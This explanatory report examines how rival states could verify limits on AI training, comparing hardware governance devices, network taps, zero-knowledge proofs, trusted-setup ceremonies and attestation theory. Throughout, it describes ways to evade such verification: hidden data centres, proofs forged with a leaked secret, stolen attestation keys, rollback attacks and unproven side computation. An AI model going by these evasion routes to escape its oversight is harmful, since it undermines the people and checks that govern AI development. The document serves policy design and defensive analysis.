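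A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding, and they cover only the requests A has recorded, so B would still need the taps to know whether the record was complete.

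The two designs make different demands on A and B:

| | FlexHEG | Low-trust system |
|---|---|---|
| Digital equipment both states must trust | The guarantee processor, unless each side supplies its own | None |
| Physical parts both must trust | The enclosure | Splitters, one-way links and shielding |
| Protection against A's technicians | The enclosure and random inspections | Guards, cameras and random inspections |
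| Use with existing AI chips | Possible for some versions, with a poorer view of the chip's work | Yes |
| Hardest thing to establish | The finished devices match the design, and a state cannot defeat the enclosure | All outgoing traffic has an innocent explanation, and the audit room does not leak |

For an agreement in the next few years, the low-trust system looks more promising because it does not require new AI chips or a way to prove that a complex chip is trustworthy, although it depends much more on the guards. If states had a decade to prepare, flexHEGs could give A and B a closer view of training, which is what they most need to check.

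### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification so that an agreement does not depend on any one of them. Each layer is meant to be sufficient on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, network taps (the layer where they place flexHEGs), and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

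Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in today's chips would be adequate. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. If AI chips had an unfixable flaw, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues allow that existing features might prove secure enough, but B could hardly rely on that.

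States could add taps and sensors to existing chips. The most thorough taps would still require changes to the hardware that connects the chips, and covering every chip could take millions of devices. Power sensors are simpler. B would calculate how much power and time A's declared work should have taken, then compare that with the measurements. The calculation is imprecise, so A could hide a small job within the margin of error.

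The methods that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, so a large secret project would involve many people who might talk. A could try to prevent leaks by using a small, closely watched team, which may become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

The layers add much protection only if they fail independently, as with the holders of a split key. Taps and power sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. Evidence from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies is more independent. These sources also make technical cheating riskier, because A needs people to tamper with the chips, and any of those people could reveal it.

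### What if A has a secret data centre?

Like ordinary attestation, FlexHEGs and network taps could work perfectly at A's 20 declared sites while A trains a forbidden model at an undeclared 21st.

The flexHEG designers Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that monitoring selected data centres could let an AI race continue in secret. They propose tracking chips from the factory. An international body would register chip factories, some of the machines inside them, AI chips and data centres, then inspect a random selection. A census of the chips already in use would start from chip makers' sales records, and some of those chips might be recalled and fitted with flexHEGs.

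Baker and colleagues similarly propose following samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They also propose visiting facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Satellite images could help too, though A might put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. A may be reluctant to reveal where its data centres are, in case B attacks them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk.

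Intelligence agencies would look for sites missing from the register. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspected Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The case shows that an agency can find a secret facility, but also that a state can get a long way towards building one.

Operating licences could also make a hidden data centre useless, if the owner had to prove compliance to renew them. The licence check needs much stronger protection against tampering than the monitoring of declared sites, because no inspector will visit a hidden site to look for broken enclosures and the owner has unlimited time to attack the check in private. Licensing also can't restrict chips already sold without the check.

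Aarne and Petrie think it would be very difficult to prove that no secret government data centres are missing from a register, especially if governments can make companies falsify records. But they expect that states could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to roughly the level of other minor sources, such as gaming chips in private homes.

Whether that is low enough depends on the rule. A hidden group of 2,000 chips like A's would need about four years to reach the 10^26 limit, which gives B time to find it. But if a census traced 99 per cent of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not link to a company, 45,000 would remain untraced. A state that had collected all of them could reach the limit in about 64 days. A rule about how states use finished models would be even harder to enforce, because running a stolen or secretly copied model takes far fewer chips than training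 one.

The gap also grows over time, because faster chips and more efficient training methods let a hidden site of the same size produce a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently prevent any particular capability from spreading. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced systems long enough for states to prepare defences. On that view, B can tolerate a small hidden data centre as long as it stays well behind the declared ones.

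## What is a trusted setup, and how did proof systems come to share one?

A zero-knowledge proof might replace the audit room in Cankaya's low-trust system. It would show B that a program produced a stated result without revealing A's secret inputs. For example, A could prove that a model with a certain published hash scored at least 90 per cent on a safety test while keeping the model secret.

The proofs that matter here are also succinct, meaning they are short and quick to check even when the computation was long. Fuchsbauer's *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* gives typical figures of less than a kilobyte for the proof and a few milliseconds for the check. SNARK stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Non-interactive" means A sends a single message, which anyone can check later.

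### How a long computation becomes a short proof

A prover first rewrites the program as a circuit of additions and multiplications. It runs the circuit, records the value on every wire, and encodes the record in polynomials. Certain equations between these polynomials hold everywhere only if every gate gave the right output.

B can then test the equations at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at at most a million points, and real systems have about 10^77 points to choose from. If A got even one gate wrong, the test will almost certainly fail.

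A publishes commitments that fix its polynomials before it learns which point B will test. Otherwise, it could invent polynomials that pass the test. Many systems make these commitments with a method called KZG, after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. KZG needs parameters made from a secret number, τ (tau).

### The powers of tau

The arithmetic from the escrow example works here too. It uses powers of 8 and keeps only the remainder after division by 103, so the exponents start again after 17. Suppose someone picks τ = 4 and publishes 8 raised to the powers 1, τ and τ²:

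8¹ → 8, 8⁴ → 79, 8¹⁶ → 13

These three numbers are the parameters, which cryptographers call a structured reference string. In real systems the parameters are points on an elliptic curve, and there may be millions of them. Nobody knows a practical way to compute τ from them.

To commit to the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x², A combines the parameters using its coefficients:

8⁷ × 79³ × 13⁵ → 34

The result is 8 raised to the power f(τ), which is 14 here, although A never learned τ.

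Suppose B now asks for the value of f at 1. The true answer is 15. If f(1) = 15, then f(x) − 15 divides exactly by x − 1, and the quotient is 5x + 8. A commits to this quotient in the same way and gets 8⁸ × 79⁵ → 23, which is 8¹¹. B checks that

f(τ) − 15 = quotient(τ) × (τ − 1)

With τ = 4, the left side is −1 and the right side is 11 × 3 = 33. Both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 17, so the check passes. B does not know τ either, but certain elliptic curves have an operation called a pairing, which lets B check one multiplication between hidden numbers.

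To claim that f(1) = 5, A would have to divide f(x) − 5 by x − 1. The division leaves a remainder, so A has no quotient to commit to. But someone who knows that τ = 4 can divide numbers instead of polynomials. f(4) − 5 is 9 and τ − 1 is 3, so the quotient is 3. The forger publishes 8³ → 100, and B's check passes because 3 × 3 = 9.

In a full proof system, the same trick lets anyone who knows τ forge a proof that a model passed a test it failed. The forged proof looks just like a genuine one, so B would have no more warning than if someone had copied an attestation key.

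### Why the secret has to exist, and what it exposes

It would be better to create the parameters without anyone knowing τ, but Fuchsbauer writes that nobody knows how to do this in one step. The weakness also comes from the way this kind of system guarantees privacy. To show that a proof reveals nothing about A's inputs, cryptographers describe an imaginary simulator that knows the secret behind the parameters and can produce convincing proofs without those inputs. If nobody can tell the simulator's proofs from A's, A's proofs cannot reveal the inputs. But a simulator that needs no inputs can also "prove" false statements, so anyone who learns the secret can forge proofs.

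A leaked τ destroys soundness, the property that nobody can prove a false statement. This is an integrity failure that hurts B, but it does not automatically expose A's inputs. In Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses SNARKs to hide payments, someone who knew the secret could create counterfeit coins but, according to Fuchsbauer's analysis, still could not see who had paid whom.

Privacy can fail when someone deliberately malforms the parameters. Fuchsbauer describes a scheme for selling information, such as the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the buyer generated the parameters and the seller used them to prove that the solution was correct. Campanelli and three colleagues found that a dishonest buyer could choose malformed parameters and learn something about the solution from the proof before paying. The prover can prevent this by checking the structure of the parameters first. Fuchsbauer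 showed that several leading systems either allow this check already or need only four extra elements to allow it, and that the check preserves privacy even when the setup is malicious, under a plausible mathematical assumption.

With only two parties, B could therefore generate the parameters alone, since it has no reason to forge proofs to itself, and A could check their structure before using them. The proofs would not convince anyone else, such as a third state, because B might have given τ to A or forged a proof in A's name.

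### One honest participant is enough

Several parties can build τ together so that none of them knows it. Suppose a new participant receives the parameters 8, 79 and 13 and picks a secret of its own, s = 2. It raises the second parameter to the power s and the third to the power s²:

79² → 61, 13⁴ → 30

The new parameters are 8, 61 and 30, and they belong to a new secret, τ = 4 × 2 = 8. The participant does not need to know the old τ to compute them. It also publishes a short proof that it knows s and built on the previous parameters, then deletes s.

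Without the proof of the update, a dishonest participant could discard everyone else's contributions and substitute parameters made from a τ they know. Anyone can use pairings to check that the new parameters follow from the old ones and still have the right structure, but there is no way to check that the participant deleted s.

After n updates, the secret is the product

τ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If even one participant chose its number at random and destroyed it, the others cannot work out τ by pooling theirs, so the setup fails only if every participant is dishonest or careless. With five participants who each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the risk of failure is 0.00003 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for the 3-of-5 licence key. Unlike licence holders, the setup participants cannot block anything later, because nobody needs them after they finish.

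The weak point is again the participants' independence. If they all ran the same faulty program, they could all leak their secrets at once. If B contributes a number, destroys it and confirms that the final parameters include its contribution, it has to trust only its own staff and computer.

### The Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies

Cryptographers call these joint setups ceremonies. Zcash's original ceremony had only six participants because the protocol could not handle many more, according to the Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. Pruden and Matlala (2021) explain that participants around the world had to remain available throughout. An interruption could ruin the ceremony, which discouraged participants from trying unusual precautions.

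A protocol published in 2017 let people contribute to a setup one at a time and then leave. It also divided the setup into a general phase, called Powers of Tau, and a second phase for the specific program the proofs would cover. Zcash used it for its Sapling upgrade.

| Ceremony | Dates | Contributions | What the parameters serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zcash | Before the currency's launch | 6 | One version of Zcash |
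| Powers of Tau | November 2017 to April 2018 | 87 | Any suitable program up to a size limit, after another phase |
| Zcash Sapling | May to August 2018 | More than 90 | The Sapling upgrade |
| Ethereum KZG | January to August 2023 | 141,416 | An Ethereum upgrade that uses KZG commitments |

The Sapling parameters are safe only if at least one person was honest in each of the two phases. Participants used many kinds of hardware, and some destroyed it afterwards. Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to seed their random number generator.

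Ethereum's ceremony ran for 208 days and received 141,416 contributions, about one every two minutes. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) warns against treating that figure as a count of people, because many contributions came from linked addresses that a single person or group controlled. Repeat contributions did not harm the result, but they did not make it much safer, since someone willing to keep one secret instead of deleting it would probably keep all of them.

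The organisers also reserved two weeks for 14 special contributions, whose sources of randomness included a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog's dinner. Not all of these contributions relied on random numbers from the ceremony's website, which reduced the risk that a single flaw would compromise every contribution. Several of the teams documented their methods under their own names, so anyone trying to fake the whole ceremony would have had to recruit or impersonate them.

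Somebody still has to check the finished parameters, and the designers of the 2017 protocol expected the coordinator and interested volunteers to do it. They estimated that verifying one update could take 55 minutes for a circuit with about two million multiplications. At that rate, 87 updates would take about 80 hours. Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, argues that relying on the coordinator and volunteers leaves room for attacks unless every user, or every participant, verifies the final parameters. Baghery proposes checking many updates together, which is much faster.

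The last step of a ceremony can also add a trust assumption. Organisers of the Zcash ceremonies finished by mixing in a random beacon, a public value that nobody should be able to predict or control. *Snarky Ceremonies*, a 2021 paper, argues that when the beacon comes from a blockchain, the people who produce its blocks can bias the value. The paper describes a way to run a secure ceremony without a beacon.

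### From one setup per program to one for many

*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) described one of the most compact of these systems, known as Groth16. Its proofs consist of three curve points, but each program needs its own parameters, so changing the program requires another ceremony. This would inconvenience an AI developer whenever it changed a model's architecture. Retraining the same architecture would not require a new ceremony, provided the circuit took the weights as an input.

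The general phase of the 2017 protocol was a partial solution, because many projects can use its results and then run only the phase specific to their own program. The *Perpetual Powers of Tau* ceremony has been collecting contributions for this purpose since 2019 and supports circuits with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints. But once a project has begun its specific phase, it can't use new contributions to the general phase without starting the specific phase over.

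In 2018, Groth and four co-authors found a SNARK whose parameters were both universal and updatable. Universal parameters work for every program up to a maximum size. Updatable parameters can take a new contribution at any time. A newcomer who distrusts all the earlier participants can add a secret number and then trust any proof made with the new parameters, but not earlier proofs.

However, the structured reference string grew with the square of the program's size. A program with a million steps would have needed about a trillion elements, which would fill tens of terabytes. In *Sonic* (Maller and colleagues, 2019), the string grew only in proportion to the program's size. Later that year, *Marlin* (Chiesa, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reported proving times about ten times shorter than Sonic's, and *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) achieved a similar improvement with a different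 method.

The table compares the systems' proof sizes and proving work. The proof sizes for Groth16 and Marlin come from the documentation for the software library *ark-marlin 0.3.0*. Those for Sonic and PLONK are based on an assumed 48 bytes for each curve point and 32 for each ordinary number. The figures for proving work include only operations on curve points, the measure that Gabizon and colleagues used, and are for a program with twice as many additions as multiplications.

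| System | Setup | Proof size | Proving work, with Groth16 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (2016) | A new one for each program | 192 bytes | 1 |
| Sonic (2019) | Universal and updatable | About 1,470 bytes | About 23 |
| PLONK (2019) | Universal and updatable | About 560 or 660 bytes | About 2.3, for the larger proof |
| Marlin (2019) | Universal and updatable | 784 or 880 bytes | Roughly a tenth of Sonic's |
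| STARKs (2018) | No secret | Often hundreds of kilobytes | Not comparable, as they use hashes |

Gabizon and colleagues estimate that PLONK needs 1.1 times the work of Groth16 when a circuit contains no additions, and three times the work when it contains five additions for each multiplication. AI models mostly compute sums of products, with about one addition for each multiplication, so they would fall towards the lower end of that range.

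A universal setup therefore requires perhaps twice the proving work and a few hundred extra bytes. That seems worthwhile for anyone who expects to change programs. A universal setup also concentrates the risk, because a compromised τ would let someone forge proofs for every program that uses the same parameters.

### Proofs without a secret

STARKs avoid the problem by having no τ. *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2018) introduced them. The T stands for "transparent", which a later paper by Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues defines as meaning that everything the verifier sends is public random data. In practice, a hash function produces these random values from A's commitments, so B doesn't have to send anything. B has to trust the hash function, which any cryptographer can examine, but doesn't have to trust anyone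 to have deleted τ.

STARKs should also remain secure against quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate τ from the published parameters of Groth16, PLONK or any similar system, even if the participants had destroyed their secrets. Proofs that B had already received and dated would still be good evidence, but B could not trust new ones.

The disadvantage of systems without a secret setup is the size of their proofs. In 2018, these were hundreds of kilobytes even for modest programs, except in systems whose proofs took much longer to check. Large or slow proofs are a serious problem on a blockchain, where thousands of computers may have to store and verify every one. Some developers therefore make a STARK and then use Groth16 to prove that they have checked it, as the forum post *Proof Size of Pairing-based SNARKs* describes. The final proof is tiny, but it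 depends on a trusted setup again.

A and B have little reason to make that trade. B could store a million 500-kilobyte proofs in half a terabyte, less than a single intermediate version of a large model might need. Unless they wanted to publish proofs on a blockchain, they could use a system without a secret and avoid both the ceremony and any later argument about whether someone had kept the secret.

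### What proofs cost for AI

For AI, proving time is a much bigger obstacle than the setup. In 2019, Gabizon and colleagues could prove a circuit of just over a million gates in less than 23 seconds on a tablet. A model with 13 billion parameters performs about 26 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At the same rate, proving one token would take about a week, if the tablet had enough memory.

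Systems designed for AI are far faster. zkLLM, for example, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model of that size. If the pass covered 2,000 tokens, the model would need about 5.2 × 10¹³ operations, which a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in 0.13 seconds. Proving would then take about 6,000 times as long as running the model. This estimate is rough, and the ratio would be higher for a shorter input.

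An overhead of that size may be acceptable for inference, because B can ask for proofs of a small random sample of answers. Training is much harder to prove. If the same ratio applied, proving a whole run of 10²⁶ operations would take all 200,000 of A's chips about 240 years.

B could ask for proofs of only some training steps. A would publish a hash of the model after each step, B would choose steps at random, and A would prove that each chosen step led correctly from one hash to the next. If at least 3 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. But in a run of a million steps, proving those 100 would add about 60 per cent to the computing A did for training. Rerunning them in an audit room would add about 0.01 per cent for each cluster that reran them.

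Using proofs to keep B's computers away from A's data therefore takes a great deal of computation. A might accept this overhead for inference, where a modest number of samples gives useful assurance. For training at the treaty limit, the overhead would have to fall by a factor of perhaps a hundred before sampled proofs used less than 1 per cent of the run's compute.

### Work that no proof covers

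Even if proofs took no computation to produce, they could not show that A had kept to the limit. A proof shows only that a stated program, applied to committed inputs, gave a stated result, and does not rule out other computation. A could train a small model, prove every step of it, and train a forbidden one on the rest of its chips.

Neither a different setup nor a STARK would help, because the missing fact is not part of the statement being proved. The proof will also be valid if A misleads B by committing to a harmless dataset and training a model on it purely for show. A proof also does not reveal which chips did the work, so A could generate it at an undeclared site.

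B could try to account for all of A's computing power instead. Suppose A proves that its declared work used 60 per cent of its chips' capacity and claims that the chips were otherwise idle. The remaining 40 per cent could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two years at one site, or in about five weeks across all 20 sites working together. B would need power meters, network taps or inspectors to find out whether the chips had been idle.

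## Is a chip maker's attestation key like a trusted setup?

Anyone who learns a ceremony's secret or a chip's attestation key can forge results that pass B's checks. The two have little else in common, because a ceremony's participants are supposed to destroy their secret, while a chip has to keep using its key.

### A deleted secret and a working one

Once a ceremony has finished, nobody needs τ again, because A can make proofs from the public parameters alone. Someone who wants τ must find a copy that a participant failed to delete. A chip, however, needs its attestation key for every new report, so A has daily physical access to 200,000 GPUs with working keys for as long as the hardware is in service. The manufacturer also has to keep the keys that certify new chips.

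Trusted setup ceremonies also leave public evidence that a suspicious state can check and add to, whereas B has no comparable record of how a chip received its key in the factory.

Chip makers could perhaps borrow this idea by having B supply a random number for each chip, which the chip would combine with the manufacturer's number to form its key. The manufacturer could not then impersonate the chip if it had kept only its own number. This is an extrapolation from ceremonies, not an existing proposal for AI chips, and it would not stop A from extracting the finished key.

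A leak also does more damage in attestation because it can expose secret data. Someone who learns τ can forge proofs but does not automatically see the honest prover's inputs. With a stolen attestation key, however, A can sign a false report that an ordinary encryption key belongs to a protected program. If B then encrypts its secret test questions with that key, A can read them.

### Five participants and five links

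The way failures combine matters even more. A ceremony with five participants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being dishonest or careless, has a failure risk of only about 3 in 10 million, because all five have to fail. Attestation needs several things to be true at once. *TrustMee* (2026), a design in which a device supplies the software for checking its own reports, lists assumptions that would suit almost any attestation scheme. The hardware signs only true statements, the checking software interprets them correctly, standard cryptography is secure, the certificates lead back to genuine chips, and no attacker controls the computer that does the checking. If each of these five has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

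1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

or about 23 per cent. This is more than 700,000 times the ceremony's risk, although each link is exactly as reliable as each participant.

Security proofs add up risks in much the same way. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) proves that an attacker's chance of passing off a false signing key is at most the chance of breaking the attestation plus the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The design needs no certificate authority, but according to the paper, users have to trust the hardware manufacturer's root instead.

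The 5 per cent figures are invented, and assuming that failures are independent makes ceremonies look safer than they are. The table shows what happens when failures are related or one of them is much more likely.

| Assumption about the five risks | Ceremony fails | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| As above, plus a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all five | 1.0% | 23.4% |
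| All five always fail together, 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Independent, but one risk is 90% | 0.0006% | 91.9% |

Adding participants to a ceremony cannot reduce the risk from a flaw they all share. Correlation between failures helps in attestation, however, because several links that break together do no more harm than one.

The last row is closest to B's situation. A ceremony can include a participant whom everyone distrusts, because one honest participant among the others is enough to keep it secure, but attestation has no similar protection against a state with a good laboratory and unlimited access to the chips.

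B could make attestation a little more like a ceremony by requiring the same computation on two manufacturers' hardware, much as Schnabl and colleagues suggest for audits, and accepting the result only if both reports agree. If each report had an independent 22.6 per cent chance of being unreliable, there would be a 5.1 per cent chance that both were unreliable, but a 40 per cent chance of a failure on at least one machine, which could expose secrets. The failures would hardly be independent, though, because A would have physical access to both machines.

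### What universal composability means

These calculations treat B's inspection as if nobody else used attestation, but a manufacturer's keys also serve banks, cloud customers and other governments. Universal composability is a strict cryptographic standard for whether a protocol stays secure when many others are running. Canetti's 2007 survey, *Treading the Impossible*, explains how it works.

The designer first imagines an ideal version of the task, in which A and B give their inputs to an honest third party. If A wants to commit to a value, for example, the third party keeps it secret and unchanged until A asks to reveal it. An imaginary observer, called the environment, chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can run any other protocols at the same time.

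The real protocol is secure if the observer cannot tell it from the ideal version. More exactly, for every attacker on the real protocol there must be a simulator, an imaginary attacker on the ideal version, such that for every observer

|P(observer answers "real" in the real version) − P(observer answers "real" in the ideal version)|

is negligible. The simulator has to imitate the whole attack using only what the honest third party would reveal. If it can, the attack gained nothing that the ideal version would not have given away. Canetti's composition theorem then lets designers put the real protocol in place of the honest third party inside any larger system.

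Two parties cannot meet this standard for even a simple commitment without some kind of setup. Suppose a dishonest A sends B a commitment. In the ideal version, the third party needs the value immediately, so the simulator has to work it out from A's message. Without setup, the simulator has no information that an honest B lacks, so if it can work out the value, B can too, and the commitment doesn't hide it.

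A trusted setup gets around this by letting the simulator create the public parameters in the proof and keep the secret behind them, which it uses to read A's value. Nobody has that secret in the real protocol, so B still can't read the value.

### When every protocol shares the setup

The simulator can create the parameters only if they belong to one run of one protocol. Real parameters are usually public and serve many protocols for years. *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) therefore lets the observer see and use the parameters directly. The simulator can no longer substitute its own, because the observer would notice the change.

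Canetti and colleagues proved that no two-party protocol can achieve an ideal commitment if the global setup provides only public information. They also give examples of problems caused by sharing a setup. One commitment protocol is secure when each use has its own parameters but becomes "malleable" when two uses share them, so an attacker may be able to turn someone else's commitment into a related one without opening it.

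Sharing can also destroy deniability. In the ideal version, state A can convince state B of a claim without giving B any evidence it could show others. If A instead sends a proof based on public parameters, B can pass it to a third state, which can check it too.

Canetti and colleagues solve this by adding a little private information. In an augmented reference string, a trusted body, which could be something like a post office, publishes the parameters and offers each participant a personal key derived from a master secret. Honest participants never ask for theirs. The simulator can collect the dishonest participants' keys, which are enough to simulate their attacks without endangering anyone else. A commitment remains secure even if the master secret leaks after the commitment is complete.

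### The manufacturer's key as a global setup

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, applied this reasoning to trusted execution environments. They represent all the world's attesting processors as one ideal machine with a single manufacturer's signing key, msk, and a register of everyone who owns a processor. An owner installs a program, receives a random identifier for it, and supplies inputs. The machine runs the program and returns the output with a signature:

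σ = Sign(msk; session, identifier, program, output)

Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The signature is anonymous, so it shows that a genuine processor ran the program but not whose processor it was.

An attested machine is hard to treat as an ideal third party in a security proof, even if it runs any program honestly and keeps its secrets, because the simulator does not have the manufacturer's secret signing key (msk). Without msk, the simulator cannot alter a signed message. It also cannot replace the machine with a copy under its own key, because the observer already knows the manufacturer's public key from other protocols. Using a separate manufacturer's key for every protocol would remove the problem, but then even one user's different applications would each need new keys.

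Suppose A has a secure processor and B does not. Pass and colleagues prove that A and B cannot, in general, carry out a composable joint computation without some further setup. If a dishonest B commits to a value, the simulator has to read that value from B's messages without a secure processor, because it can use only what B has. The honest A does have a processor, so A could read anything the simulator could.

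If both parties have processors, they can compute any function together. Each party gives its input to its own processor, and the two processors agree on an encryption key, exchange the inputs and calculate the result. The simulator can read what a dishonest party gives its processor, so it doesn't need to decode anything. Deniability also returns, because B could have used its own processor to produce any signature it shows to a third state.

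The program in this protocol contains a deliberate backdoor. It accepts an extra value, which honest users leave blank. If an owner fills it in, the processor signs that value instead of the true result. The simulator needs the backdoor to obtain a genuine signature on a result it learned from the ideal third party. A dishonest owner can also use it, but only to change the output of its own processor.

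With only one processor, composable computation is possible if the parties add an augmented reference string. The processor's owner proves to the recipient, B, that it has either a valid attestation or B's personal key, without showing the attestation or revealing which of the two it has. B knows that it never requested its personal key, so it believes the attestation exists, but a third state cannot be sure that B never requested the key. The processor does the heavy computation, whereas earlier protocols that used only the reference string needed cryptographic work that grew with the program's running time.

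But the extra setup also creates a master secret. Whoever holds it can calculate B's personal key and could use that key to convince B that a nonexistent attestation is real. Pass and colleagues suggest that the chip manufacturer could run the setup. B would then not have to trust another organisation, but the manufacturer would have one more way to deceive B.

Pass and colleagues also studied fairness, which means that neither party can take the result and leave the other without it. In the solution for two processors with trusted clocks, both processors calculate the result but hold it back, set to release it at an extremely distant time. They then exchange messages, and each message halves the delay. If party A quits and learns the result in round 1,000, party B will learn it by round 2,000.

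| Who has a secure processor? | Composable joint computation | Fairness for every function |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Impossible in general | Impossible |
| One party, with an augmented reference string | Possible | Impossible, even with a trusted clock |
| Both parties | Possible | Possible if both have trusted clocks |

Two parties can still toss a coin fairly if only one of them has a processor with a clock, given the augmented reference string. The processor sends the result to the other party one round before showing its owner, so the owner can't quit after seeing an unwelcome result. A and B could use something similar to choose which site to inspect next.

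### Does B want deniable evidence?

The impossibility result is less of an obstacle to governance than it seems, because B usually wants evidence that A cannot deny. If A breaks the limit, B will want to show its allies A's signed reports. Pass and colleagues do not discuss inspections, but it seems to follow that an agreement could give up deniability and make A's participation public. *Universally Composable Authentication* makes a comparable choice for ordinary public-key certificates. It argues that requirements such as strong non-transferability are often unnecessary and relaxes the ideal accordingly.

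The two-processor protocol would be a poor source of evidence. Anyone who reads the program can see that the owner may have supplied the result through the backdoor, so the signature proves nothing to outsiders. The protocol also depends on anonymous signatures, and Pass and colleagues warn that it would be insecure with signatures that identify the device. Signatures from Nvidia's GPUs do identify the device, and B needs them to so that it can detect one stolen key being used to sign for thousands of chips.

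The theorem also does not show that A and B would be safe if each built its own processors. In the 2017 model, both processors belong to the same honest machine, under a key that both parties accept. Rival states have not agreed on such a machine, and the theorem does not provide one. Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor matches their model, and they assume that attackers stay within the limits set by the processor's designer. For Intel's and AMD's current processors, those limits exclude the physical attacks that B worries about most.

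The danger of sharing keys does apply to B. If a signed report contains only a program's name and its output, A could make it for a domestic regulator and later give it to B as evidence about a different job. B can prevent this by requiring the signature to also cover the name of the agreement, the job and B's nonce.

### Enclaves that leak everything except the signing key

The ideal machine keeps a program's data secret, but real processors can leak data through their timing or power consumption. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore examines what a trusted execution environment, or enclave, could still do if it couldn't hide a program's data from its owner. The owner of such a "transparent enclave" can read the program's data and random numbers, but cannot change how the program runs or obtain the attestation key.

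An enclave that leaks its data to its owner can still prove facts about that data to others, provided the attestation key stays safe. Suppose A's enclave checks A's secret training records and signs only the answer "below the limit". The leak shows A only records it already had, and B sees only the answer. This works as a zero-knowledge proof, without the very long proving times of a cryptographic one. Tramèr and colleagues used the same principle to build a marketplace where someone who has found a software flaw can prove it before being paid.

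Pass and colleagues showed that commitments also work under a shared manufacturer's key, as long as both parties have processors. However, A can no longer keep anyone else's secrets from itself, and B has to plan for that.

| Guarantee | Ideal enclave | Transparent enclave | A has the attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved program ran correctly on A's data | Yes | Yes | No |
| B learns only the agreed result about A's data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A sends nothing else |
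| A cannot change a value committed through its enclave | Yes | Yes, if both have processors | No |
| A cannot read B's secret test questions | Yes | No | No |

Two of the research prototypes for checking claims about models differ in this way. The property attestation that Chantasantitam and colleagues designed could in principle work in a transparent enclave when A supplies both the dataset and the model. The audits that Schnabl and colleagues designed need secrecy when they run on the developer's own machine, because the developer would otherwise see the auditor's questions.

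Everything in the transparent column depends on the attestation key being much harder to steal than the rest of the enclave's data. *AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss, 2025) casts some doubt on this, noting that Intel's older SGX technology gave the enclave that signs attestations no special hardware protection, so its safety depended on careful programming. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from newer machines. A machine vulnerable to that attack belongs in the table's last column, even if its programs are perfect.

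Martinico and Kohlweiss also describe intermediate models by Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade. In one, everything leaks except the secrets used in encryption and key exchange. In another, a dishonest manufacturer can read the history of any enclave, even one with an honest owner. Both models still allow a type of private comparison in which one party learns which entries two secret lists have in common, but with a dishonest manufacturer, both parties must be honest. B might want to compare a list of smuggled serial numbers with A's inventory this way, but it could not assume that A is honest.

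### Writing the attacks into the model

Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that any real device can provide everything in the 2017 model. Their framework, AGATE, describes each device by the features it offers to programs, the attacks its owner can carry out, and the contents of its signed attestations. A protocol's designer states the minimum features the protocol needs and the worst attacks it can tolerate. The security proof then applies to any device within those limits.

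The attestation should also cover the software that provides the features. If a program relies on a clock, a signature on the program alone does not show that the clock was genuine.

A rollback attack shows why the list of attacks matters. Suppose A puts its logs inside a program on B's server that answers only 100 questions. The 2017 model allows this, and Pass and colleagues proved that even ideal scrambling of a program's code could not enforce such a limit without hardware that keeps a record of its past state. But if B can save the program's state before the first question and restore it after the hundredth, B can ask 100 more without reading the protected memory or stealing a key. AGATE sketches a defence that uses trusted storage the server's owner can't rewind.

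For A's own servers, a specification in this style might require an operation counter that never goes backwards. It might allow A to read the program's memory, stop the program or restore an old copy. The signature would cover the chip's identity, the program, its supporting software and B's nonce. This is only an illustration, but it would give A and B something more precise to negotiate over than a promise to use "secure hardware".

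AGATE is also meant to show how extra software could make a weak device as good as a strong one. Martinico and Kohlweiss offer the general version only as a conjecture, and say their method will not work for every combination of features and attacks. They also warn that researchers may discover a new attack on a device after its list is final, which could invalidate proofs that depend on the list.

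The underlying theory has also needed repairs. Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues (2020) moved global setup into the ordinary universal composability framework because the separate 2007 framework had caused confusion and incompatibility. AGATE uses the newer approach, and older proofs carry over only if they are also valid under that approach.

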